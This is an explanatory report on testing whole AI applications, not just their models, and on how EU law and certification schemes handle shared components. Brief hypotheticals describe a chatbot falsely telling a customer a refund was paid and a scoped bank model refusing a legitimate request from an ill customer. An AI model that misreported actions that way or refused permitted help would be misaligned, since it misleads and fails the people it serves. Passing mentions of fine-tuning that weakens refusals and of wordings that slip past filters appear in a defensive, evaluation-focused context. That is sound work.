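A customer of a hosted model usually can't compress it, but can add instructions, documents and tools. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, explains why a good result on a public benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) isn't enough to predict how the resulting system will behave. An invented fact may be a wrong historical date when the model is tested alone, but a nonexistent refund policy in a customer-service chat. If the chat can also pay refunds, it may pay the wrong one, or tell a customer that it has paid when it hasn't. A test of the model alone can't detect a wrong refund, because the model can't pay refunds on its own.

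A bank's system prompt can make a model behave better or worse than it did when tested on its own. If the prompt limits the model to banking, the model may refuse, as off topic, some harmful requests that it used to answer, but it may also turn away a customer who mentions an illness while asking to delay a loan payment. If the bank adds "never leave a customer without an answer", the model may start guessing at interest rates.

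Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same filters, tools and memory of earlier conversations. It also warns that tools can return garbled output or stop working. For the bank, that means testing what message a customer gets in the chat if the card software stops responding halfway through freezing a card.

### Safety filters in different settings

A filter's overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups of messages. Suppose 90% of the harmful messages in a laboratory's test are in English and 10% are in Polish, and the filter catches 97% of those in English and 77% of those in Polish. The overall figure is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 77% = 95%. A bank in Warsaw that relied on this figure would expect the filter to miss 5 in 100 harmful messages, but it would miss 23 in 100 if they were all in Polish.

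Whether a result holds also depends on the product's subject area. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters alongside language models on high-risk medical questions and found that the filters failed in different ways from the models. It recommends safety tests specific to medicine before anyone uses such systems in that field. A filter that has learned to spot crude threats may not recognise a dangerous request in clinical language, and one that reacts to drug names may repeatedly block a pharmacist's legitimate questions.

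The harm in answering a question depends partly on who is asking, so whether a filter should block it can vary by product. Blocking a question about the fatal dose of a painkiller is probably a mistake when a hospital nurse asks it, but correct in a children's homework app. The filter therefore has a different error rate in each product, even though it treats the message identically.

The share of messages that are harmful also matters, often more than people expect. A filter might catch 95% of harmful messages and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones both on a public forum, where 10% of messages are harmful, and in the bank's chat, where 0.1% are.

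| Per 100,000 messages | Forum, 10% harmful | Bank, 0.1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 10,000 | 100 |
| Harmful messages flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 1,800 | 1,998 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 4.5% |

If the filter catches a share *c* of harmful messages and wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless ones, and a share *p* of all messages is harmful, then the share of flags that are correct is *cp* / (*cp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When *p* is very small, most flags are wrong even if *f* is low, because harmless messages far outnumber harmful ones.

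On the forum, about five in six flagged messages are harmful. At the bank, a reviewer would read about 22 flagged messages to find one harmful one, and blocking flagged messages automatically would stop 1,998 harmless messages along with 95 harmful ones. Half of the bank's flags would be right only if the filter wrongly flagged about 0.1% of harmless messages, a twentieth of the present rate.

The laboratory's test may give a misleading idea of how often the filter's blocks will be right in the bank's product. On the invented certificate, 1,960 of the filter's 2,010 blocks were right, or 97.5%, but only because the laboratory had made more than a quarter of its requests harmful. The bank should take the two error rates from the certificate, if they apply to its customers at all, and estimate the share of harmful messages from its own records.

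### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals in the United States have used a shared prediction model whose accuracy depended heavily on the setting. Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, supplies a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals then adopted it.

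Researchers usually express the accuracy of such a model as the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 50%. Epic reported an AUC of 76% to 83%. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported 63% for 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays but missed 67% of those in which the patient had sepsis (1,709 of 2,552). About 12% of its alerts were right.

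Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted the cases hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on that measure by flagging patients whose sepsis the staff have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one public health authorities use, and removed scores from patients whose alert came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, but Singh did not call Epic's analysis wrong. The two sides had measured different things, and the Michigan figure was the relevant one for a hospital that wanted help with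 the cases its doctors miss.

Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

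In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different statistical method and which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUCs from 82% to 92%. Epic had reported 83% to 86%, so its figures were about right this time. The first version had AUCs of 65% to 84% at the same four systems. In August 2025, by Epic's count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

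Even with a good AUC, the share of sepsis cases the model caught depended on each hospital's alert threshold and on when a usable score became available. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan had to set the threshold at a score of 14, and another health system had to set it at 37. At 37, Michigan would have missed many more patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, and 30% of Michigan's sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis before the model had a usable score. Catching 60% of the remaining patients means catching about 42% of all sepsis patients.

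The arithmetic in the filter example also applies to these hospitals. The model flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 12% at Oregon Health & Science University. Yet 20% of flagged patients at MetroHealth had sepsis, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. All four hospital systems had tuned the model before using it, so the study doesn't show how well it would work at another hospital without tuning.

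### Singapore's tests of whole applications

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent agency, IMDA, started a pilot in which outside firms tested applications instead of the models inside them. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 applications and 16 testing firms. Almost all the applications were already in use at places such as banks, hospitals and an airport.

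Ready-made benchmarks were of limited use. Testers ran them on five applications, mostly to check for general problems such as toxic content. They simulated unusual situations for ten applications and prepared use-specific data for nine. Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding or making realistic test data, by far the most common difficulty.

Each team also had to decide what would count as a failure. For MIND Interview's tool for screening job candidates, the tester compared outcomes by sex and race. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one measure was the share of refused requests that it should have answered. Changi General Hospital's application summarised medical reports and recommended follow-up for each patient. According to the report, a missing detail such as the number of polyps in a colonoscopy report can make a summary worthless, however good the rest is. The omission might barely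 lower a general score for summaries.

At the hospital, the testing firm Softserve also checked the application's intermediate steps. It compared the facts the model had extracted with a correct list, then ran the extracted facts through the medical guideline's decision tree to see what recommendation should follow. If the final advice was wrong, the hospital could use these checks to tell whether the model had misread the report or misapplied the guideline, which a tester could not tell from the final advice alone.

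Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, which a small company might manage. But most used only a few hundred test cases. If 300 representative cases produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, estimates in the report that catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time, with 99.99% confidence, takes about 10,000 prompts. That is too low, because 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000 prompts.

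The organisers chose not to see the test results, so it's impossible to tell from the pilot how often an application failed even though its model had passed. The pilot does show how much of the necessary testing could not have been done on the model beforehand.

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025, and by May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). Testers tried one of these, an internal chatbot at Kasikorn Business Technology Group, in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. Practitioners had already concluded that a company can't copy a safety filter's settings from one application to another, according to the foundation's *AI Assurance Reflections, Insights and Readiness for 2026*.

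### When a neighbouring system changes

A careful test of a whole application can go out of date even when nobody has changed the application. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) gives the example of an imaginary hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, each assessed separately. Before an operation, System A estimates the patient's risk of death or serious complications. System B suggests anaesthetic doses during the operation. System C monitors patients on the ward afterwards and alerts staff when one gets worse, and System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

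C depends on A's risk ratings. It raises an alarm at a small change in vital signs if A has rated the patient high-risk, but only at a larger change if A has rated the patient low-risk, so that nurses don't get too many needless alarms. C's vendor tested these thresholds with the ratings A gave at the time.

A's vendor then recalibrates A on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. Suppose the old version rated an 80-year-old woman high-risk for her operation, and the new version correctly rates her low-risk. C now sends an alert only after a larger change, so the alarm comes later than it would have before the update. C's vendor chose that looser threshold when the low-risk group was mostly younger, and an older patient may have less time between the first signs of trouble and an emergency. Meanwhile, D has detected no sign of deterioration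 and may suggest giving her a bed with less supervision.

C has not changed, and A has improved. Schnurr thinks EU law would probably not treat A's update as a substantial modification, a change that requires a new assessment, because the update followed a plan declared in advance. But C's approval depended on what A's "low-risk" rating meant when C's vendor tested it, and A's vendor may not know that C uses the ratings. The hospital connected the two systems, so it is probably the only party that can test the updated A with C on past patients before accepting the update.

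## How does EU law treat a shared model inside a regulated product?

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, meaning the use, context and conditions that the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A general-purpose AI model has no single intended purpose. Its provider has separate duties, and no outside body approves the model before other companies build on it. If a model maker tells a bank that its model "complies with the AI Act", this means only that the company believes it is meeting those duties.

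### Separate rules for systems and models

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The system may be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under an EU product law listed in Annex I of the AI Act and needs a third-party assessment under that law, as some medical devices and lifts do. Or it may serve a use listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan.

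The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. If the model is capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission, the EU's executive body, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026 (law firm Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026).

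Model providers can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, the legal assumption that anyone who follows the standard meets the rules. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested and recognised for this purpose. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models.

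Supervision is also divided between national and EU authorities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, makes the Commission's AI Office the supervisor of most systems that a company builds on its own model. The screening firm built its tool on someone else's model, so a national authority supervises the tool and the Commission supervises the model. A national inspector who traces a strange ranking to the model may have to ask the AI Office for information about it.

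### Notified bodies and self-assessment

Outside assessors play a smaller part than buyers tend to expect. The table combines the routes in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the July changes.

| What the provider offers | Who carries out the conformity assessment |
|---|---|
| Biometric system, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications; otherwise a notified body |
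| System for another Annex III use, such as recruitment, exams or credit scoring | The provider alone |
| High-risk system in a medical device, lift or toy | Whoever the law for that product requires, often a notified body |
| High-risk system in a car, aircraft or machine | The AI Act leaves this mostly to the law for that product |
| General-purpose model | Nobody |

When a provider assesses its own system, it checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, a manufacturer's statement that its product meets EU rules. If an employer asks for the screening tool's "EU certificate", it will therefore receive the seller's own declaration.

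For biometric systems, the assessment route depends on whether the harmonised standards are ready. According to the European Parliament, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Makers of face recognition systems will have to use a notified body if the other standards are still missing when the rules begin to apply and the Commission hasn't issued specifications in their place, even if their systems would have met every standard.

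If a notified body approves a medical device that contains the model maker's language model, the certificate covers only that device. The July amendment lets bodies that already assess medical devices and similar products check the AI requirements too, if they have shown they are competent to do so. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

The Commission may later require assessment by notified bodies for other Annex III uses. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work. Until then, the screening firm especially needs good evidence from its suppliers, because no outsider will ask to see it before the tool goes on sale.

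### Who becomes the provider under Article 25

The screening firm is the provider of its tool from the start because it developed the tool and sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 25* sets out how a company can become the provider of a high-risk system that someone else made. An employer becomes a provider if it puts its own brand on the screening tool, though the two companies may divide the duties differently by contract. A company also becomes a provider if it makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system.

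A company can also become a provider by changing what a system is for. Suppose an employer subscribes to a general chat assistant sold for drafting letters and summarising meetings, and sets it up to rank job applicants. This new use makes the assistant high-risk, so the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system and must carry out a conformity assessment, even though it has only used the software through a chat window.

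The assistant's original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system, but it must help. Under the July amendment, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation good enough to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access for testing. This is more than most customers get today. But the original provider has to disclose only the failures it knows about. If nobody has tested how the assistant treats applicants with gaps in their work history, the original provider has no result to share, and the amendment does not expressly require it to run the test.

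The original provider doesn't have to give any of this help if it has clearly specified that others are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. Providers of general-purpose systems have a second reason to exclude high-risk uses. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude such uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertisements showed recruiters using the product.

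A prudent provider will therefore exclude high-risk uses everywhere, which keeps its system out of the high-risk class and frees it from having to help anyone who ignores the exclusion. This is fair to the provider, which shouldn't have to support a use it has forbidden. But the exclusion doesn't make job applicants any safer when an employer ignores it. The employer then has all of a provider's duties and no right under this rule to the documents needed to fulfil them.

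### The written agreement with suppliers

Unlike that employer, the screening firm has built a new system from parts rather than changed the purpose of a finished one, so another paragraph of Article 25 applies. The provider of a high-risk system and each supplier of a part must specify in a written agreement the "information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment added AI models by name to the list of parts. The safety filter is also covered, whether it counts as an AI system, a tool or a component.

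This paragraph of the law has no opt-out like the one for finished systems. A supplier can still forbid customers to use its model for recruitment, and some may prefer to. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) warns that suppliers may withhold existing components from high-risk uses if they find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. The loss would be greatest in fields such as medical treatment, where AI could do much good.

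The rule exempts suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence. If the screening firm uses an open-source library to split long applications into pieces, the volunteers who maintain it have no obligations to the firm under Article 25, though the firm can read the code itself.

This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, even those published under an open-source licence. It is hard to see how this will work, because a company that publishes weights may never learn who has downloaded them, let alone who is using them to build high-risk systems. It might publish standard terms that anyone who downloads the model accepts, but the Act doesn't settle whether that would be enough.

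Schnurr describes other arrangements that the paragraph fits poorly. Many companies use a model through a cloud company that hosts models from several makers. Their contract is with the cloud company, which may not have the model maker's test results and can't promise to supply them. An AI agent may also call an outside service, such as a search engine, while working. The search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its results, but the open-source exemption doesn't cover it, because a free service isn't open-source software.

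Trade secrets are another source of dispute. Article 25 protects them when the original provider of a finished system has to help a new provider, but that express protection does not cover the article's paragraph on written agreements. The Act's introductory text says that suppliers should not have to compromise their intellectual property or trade secrets, so a model maker that declines to describe its training data in detail will probably rely on that text.

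The Act allows but doesn't require the AI Office to publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. In May 2026, the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, but it appears not to have published a draft by early December. Companies now negotiating these agreements have little guidance beyond the text of the article.

### Model documentation under Article 53

A model maker must give product makers some information even if their products aren't high-risk. Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider must tell these companies enough about the model's capabilities and limitations for them to integrate it safely and meet their own obligations.

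An annex sets the minimum content, including the tasks the model is meant for, the uses its maker accepts, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the type and origin of the training data. A developer at the bank would find most of this useful.

The results of the maker's own evaluations belong to a separate set of technical documents, which the AI Office can request but customers generally cannot. The bank could therefore receive all the documentation Article 53 entitles it to and still not know how often the model invents an interest rate. Its chat about cards and payments is unlikely to be high-risk, so the bank probably can't rely on the written agreement under Article 25 either and would have to negotiate for the results.

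Makers of open-source models do not have to give product makers these documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The maker of a smaller downloadable model therefore does not have to give the bank any documentation under Article 53, but it must reach a written agreement with the screening firm under Article 25.

### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set out when a product maker that changes a model becomes the provider of the changed model and takes on duties under Article 53. The July 2025 text is the one to use, unless the Commission's page lists a replacement. The Danish version of that page, *Retningslinjer for omfanget af forpligtelser for udbydere af AI-modeller til almen brug* (2025), is dated 18 July 2025, and the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) described the guidelines that August. Mayer Brown gives two later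 publication dates, 18 July 2026 in one passage and 28 April 2026 in another.

Under these guidelines, a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the company used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if the company doesn't know how much computing power the original training used and can't estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other.

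Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per weight for each token, or short piece of text, it learns from. Suppose the original model has 8 billion weights and its maker trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Training took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³. If the screening firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old applications of 1,000 tokens each, it uses 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5 × 10⁷) = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. It would have to use 100,000 times as many to reach the threshold.

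Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to whether a model is still safe. The customer-service models that lost most of their strong refusals were fine-tuned on only 5,000 pairs of messages. A company can weaken a model's refusals this way using far less computing power than the threshold, so it doesn't become the provider of a new model.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers from the guidelines that the original provider is responsible for the fine-tuned model in that case, unless the other company markets the modified model under its own name. This is awkward because the original provider may not know that the modified model exists.

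This hardly matters for the screening firm, which has to show that its finished tool meets the high-risk requirements whatever it has done to the model. It matters more for the bank, which could fine-tune a model for a chat that needs no conformity assessment and not have to document the result for anyone. If a company crosses the threshold, its duties as a model provider cover only its own modification.

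### Is a chatbot's safety filter a "safety component"?

A safety component of a regulated product can be a high-risk system in its own right. A component meets the Act's definition if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. This is narrower than the everyday meaning of the term, so a safety filter may not qualify.

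The July amendment added the explanation of purpose. It also states that systems used only for purposes such as user assistance, efficiency, convenience or quality control unrelated to safety are not safety components. The change, which Mayer Brown calls a narrowing, is limited because a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, whatever its maker intended. The European Commission's draft guidelines illustrate this with AI in household gas appliances. Software that makes a boiler burn gas more efficiently is a safety component if a fault could cause carbon monoxide to form, but software that only schedules the heating is not, because the worst result is a cold room or a higher bill.

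Whether a filter meets the definition depends on what the filter is for. The bank's filter stops abuse and requests for help with crime. If it failed, the bank would mostly suffer embarrassment or financial loss, and the Commission does not count reputational harm or purely financial loss as endangering health and safety. But the Commission does count harm to mental health, including trauma that significantly affects someone's ability to carry out ordinary tasks. A filter that its maker sells for preventing self-harm, such as one that stops a chatbot from encouraging suicide, therefore appears to meet the definition.

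A filter that meets the definition of a safety component is high-risk under Annex I only if it is part of a product that one of the laws listed there covers and that needs a third-party assessment. Annex III separately lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, as high-risk. A chat on a website is normally neither such a product nor critical infrastructure, so a filter that protects distressed teenagers in a companion app could be a safety component under the Act and still need no conformity assessment.

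An app that recommends insulin doses is a medical device, and a notified body would normally have to assess it. If the app's maker adds an AI filter to block dangerous doses, the filter is a safety component of the device and is high-risk. If the maker sells the filter as part of the app under its own name, Article 25 of the AI Act makes the maker the filter's provider. The company that developed the filter becomes a supplier and must sign a written agreement with the maker. A fixed rule that blocks any dose above a certain number would probably not be an AI system, so the Act would not apply to it.

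EU law takes account of ordinary filters in one other place. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from offering systems that can foreseeably generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless reasonable and adequate safeguards are in place. The amending regulation mentions filtering as a possible safeguard and requires safeguards to suit the specific system.

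### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has more direct rules on using other companies' components. It covers the security of products with digital elements, meaning software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. A manufacturer that builds in a third party's component must exercise due diligence to make sure the component doesn't weaken the product's security. Depending on the risk, this can mean running further tests or checking whether the component has a CE marking, gets regular security updates, and has known flaws listed in public databases. A component's earlier approval counts as evidence, but the manufacturer remains responsible for the whole product.

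If the manufacturer finds a security flaw in a component, it must tell whoever makes or maintains the component and deal with the flaw in its own product. If it has written a fix, it must share the code or documentation. This could be valuable for a library used in hundreds of products, because the first company to find a flaw must report it to the maker or maintainer, from whom all the others can get a fix.

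Manufacturers must also report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents to the authorities, with an early warning within 24 hours. That duty has applied since 11 September 2026. The main obligations, including due diligence on components, apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

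Open-source software often has no seller who could declare that it conforms. The Cyber Resilience Act therefore allows the Commission to set up voluntary attestation programmes, in which developers, users or others assess an open-source component against some or all of the security requirements. An attestation would cover only security, so an attested library could still have other faults, such as dropping the last page of long job applications.

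A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the declaration made under the Cyber Resilience Act covers them. The AI Act's requirements on accuracy, data and human oversight must still be assessed separately.

### The job-screening tool from design to sale

The screening firm starts by classifying its tool. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs for recruitment as high-risk. It makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work, but the firm's tool is unlikely to qualify. According to Mayer Brown's account of the draft guidelines, pointing a recruiter to relevant data may be preparatory, but making a specific recommendation or evaluation is not. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for the decision.

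According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the Commission's draft guidelines, so an employer who has a person read every rejected application is still using a high-risk tool. Selling the scoring and the ranking as two separate products wouldn't avoid that status either, because the Commission would assess linked systems as a whole. The guidelines aren't binding, and the final version is due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded.

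Next, the firm reads the model maker's terms. If they forbid use in recruitment, it needs another model. If they allow it, the firm should use the written agreement to ask for what Article 53 doesn't give it: test results on text that resembles job applications, broken down by sex, age and language where the model maker has them; known failures; access for testing; and notice before the model changes. It also needs the filter's threshold and both error rates. If the firm buys the model through a cloud company, that company has to get this information from the model maker or have the model maker supply it directly.

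The firm still has to test for itself whether the finished tool ranks applicants fairly. To check for bias against an ethnic group, the firm may need to know which applicants belong to it, and EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The amended AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use this data to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. The firm must limit who can see the data and delete it once the bias has been corrected.

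The firm then completes its technical documentation, carries out the internal assessment, signs the declaration, adds the CE marking and registers the tool in an EU database. If employers install part of the tool on their own computers, the Cyber Resilience Act will probably also apply to that software. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that employers use only through a website. The Commission's guidance of July 2026 covers the cases in between, where a program depends on processing elsewhere.

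The rules for high-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment tools, apply from 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026. Those for high-risk systems in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. The postponement also covers Article 25, so the screening firm can't yet insist on the written agreement that article requires. It can ask for the same terms in an ordinary contract, and would be wise to do so well before the deadline, since it can't finish its own assessment without the model maker's answers.

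If a tool is already on the market before the deadline of 2 December 2027, the firm can keep selling the same type and model afterwards without a conformity assessment, as long as it makes no significant change to the design. An employer who buys a screening tool in early 2028 could therefore lawfully receive one that nobody, including its maker, has assessed under the AI Act. The employer should ask when the firm first sold that version and whether a declaration of conformity exists.

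## How do other industries reuse the approval of a component?

Assessors have long approved some parts of smart cards, aircraft and encrypted devices separately from the product. The rules for these approvals specify in advance which test results the supplier hands over and which tests the product maker must still do. The screening firm, by contrast, has to negotiate both with its model maker.

### Smart cards under Common Criteria

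A bank card usually contains a chip from one company and software from another. The software may also combine one developer's operating system with other developers' applications. Evaluators using Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, wanted to examine a chip once and use the result for many applications and customers, according to *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

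A composite evaluation is an assessment of a product that reuses the results already obtained for a certified component inside it. *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), the Joint Interpretation Library's guidance for European certification schemes, describes the steps. The maker of a smart card's chip writes a security target, which states what protection the chip provides and under what conditions. A laboratory evaluates the chip against this target, and a certification body issues a certificate. The card then gets its own security target and its own evaluation, often by a different laboratory.

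The card's laboratory does not repeat the chip's functional tests. It first sorts the chip's security functions into those the card's software doesn't use, those the software calls, such as an encryption method, and those that protect the whole card, such as tamper resistance. It can set aside the unused functions. For the rest, it checks that the details in the chip's security target match what the card needs. In the guidance's example, the card needs RSA encryption with 2,048-bit keys, and the chip's security target covers keys of 1,024 and 2,048 bits. A card that needed longer keys could not rely on the chip's evaluation to cover them.

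The laboratory then confirms that the card contains the certified version of the chip and that the software follows the chip's user guide, because some of the chip's protections work only if the software switches them on. Finally, the laboratory attacks the finished card, since a secure chip and a secure program can still be insecure together. The laboratory must take these steps even if the software already has its own certificate. By the same reasoning, the bank couldn't call its chat certified just because the model and the filter each have a certificate.

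### The report for the next assessor

The chip's certificate doesn't contain enough detail for the card's laboratory to plan its attacks. The chip's laboratory therefore prepares an extract from its full evaluation technical report (ETR). This extract, called the ETR for composite evaluation, describes the attacks the chip's laboratory considered, the tests it ran, and how well the chip's protections worked.

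Only the card's laboratory and certification body receive this extract, because it contains trade secrets. The software developer gets the chip's security target and user guide, but neither the developer nor the company that pays for the card's evaluation gets the extract.

The Joint Interpretation Library's *ETR for composite evaluation* (2024), the template for the extract, includes a sample table that lists each part of a chip and whether the laboratory tested its resistance to attack. In the sample, the laboratory identified no attack scenario for the USB connection, so it checked only that the connection works. Another part passed subject to "user obligations", which means that the result holds only if the card's software takes certain steps. The chip can encrypt with AES or TDES, but the certificate covers only AES, so a card that used TDES would depend on an uncertified function even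 though it contained a certified chip.

A similar extract for the model maker's filter could list the wordings that got past it. An assessor of the bank's chat could then try them on the finished product without revealing them to the bank or the public. In the EU's certification scheme for Common Criteria, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the component's laboratory and certification body to share the relevant information with those assessing the composite product. The written agreement under Article 25 of the AI Act, by contrast, is between the supplier and the product maker.

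This arrangement needs an outside assessor for the finished product as well as the component. Common Criteria forbids self-assessment, but the screening firm will assess its own tool under the AI Act. No independent assessor would receive a confidential report on the model unless the firm voluntarily hired one.

### The 18-month limit

The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) lets the card's laboratory reuse the chip's extract only if the laboratory submits its own complete attack results before the extract is 18 months old. If the product has several layers, the oldest extract sets the deadline. For example, if the chip's extract is dated 1 March 2025 and the operating system's is dated 1 February 2026, a laboratory evaluating a payment application on top of both has until 1 September 2026 to submit its results.

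The 18-month limit applies to the age of the attack tests used in a new evaluation, not to the card's certificate, which can normally last up to five years under the EU scheme. Attackers may learn new ways to break a chip even if it stays the same, and a certification body can demand a reassessment sooner if methods of attack change significantly. Under the 2018 guidance, if an extract was too old, the chip's certification body could confirm that the results still held, so new tests were not always needed.

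PSA Certified, another security scheme for hardware and software, puts no expiry dates on its certificates. Its *Certificate Validity* advises readers to consider that confidence in a certificate falls with time, and holders to think about renewing it each year. A laboratory may be able to judge how much confidence in a two-year-old attack test has fallen, but the bank probably can't. For a safety filter, a fixed time limit would be more useful, and 18 months may be too long if people find new ways around filters every few weeks.

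### Reusable software in aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Reusable Software Components* (2004) how it accepts software, such as libraries and operating systems, for use in more than one aircraft system. The guidance is voluntary, and the FAA still lists it as active. The component's developer asks for full, partial or no credit for each objective in DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software.

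Full credit means that the developer's evidence meets the objective and the product maker has nothing left to do. If the product maker has to run another test, the credit is partial, however clearly the developer has explained the test. The developer also states its assumptions for each objective, for example that the product maker will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). A product maker with a different compiler loses credit for the objectives that depend on that assumption but can keep the rest.

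The FAA issues an acceptance letter only after it has approved a product that contains the component. If a later product uses the same component unchanged and within the letter's limits, the FAA does not normally review the component's data again. But the FAA must state in the letter that acceptance in one project is not approval in another. The maker of the later product still measures timing and memory use on its own computer, tests the component with the surrounding software, and looks into any safety problems the component has had in service.

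An early case was a module that compresses speech for aircraft radios. Aviation Today's *Reusable Software Components* (2005) reports that a Collins radio containing the module was certified on a Delta Air Lines Boeing 737-800 in October 2004, and that the module's acceptance letter followed in January. The acceptance was specific to the hardware, so moving the module to a different platform would require some requalification. Aviation Week's *LynuxWorks has received an FAA* reports that the maker of the LynxOS-178 operating system also received an acceptance letter and expected reuse to save its customers time and money.

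Several of the FAA's detailed rules would suit a safety filter. The developer must analyse every setting that a user can change and should list the tests each one affects. Under this rule, the filter's maker would have to tell the bank which test results no longer apply at a lower threshold. The developer also hands over its list of unsolved problems, keeps a list of everyone who uses the component, and sets up a way for them to report faults. The developer may use an escrow arrangement to withhold its source code from the product maker, but the FAA must be able to inspect everything.

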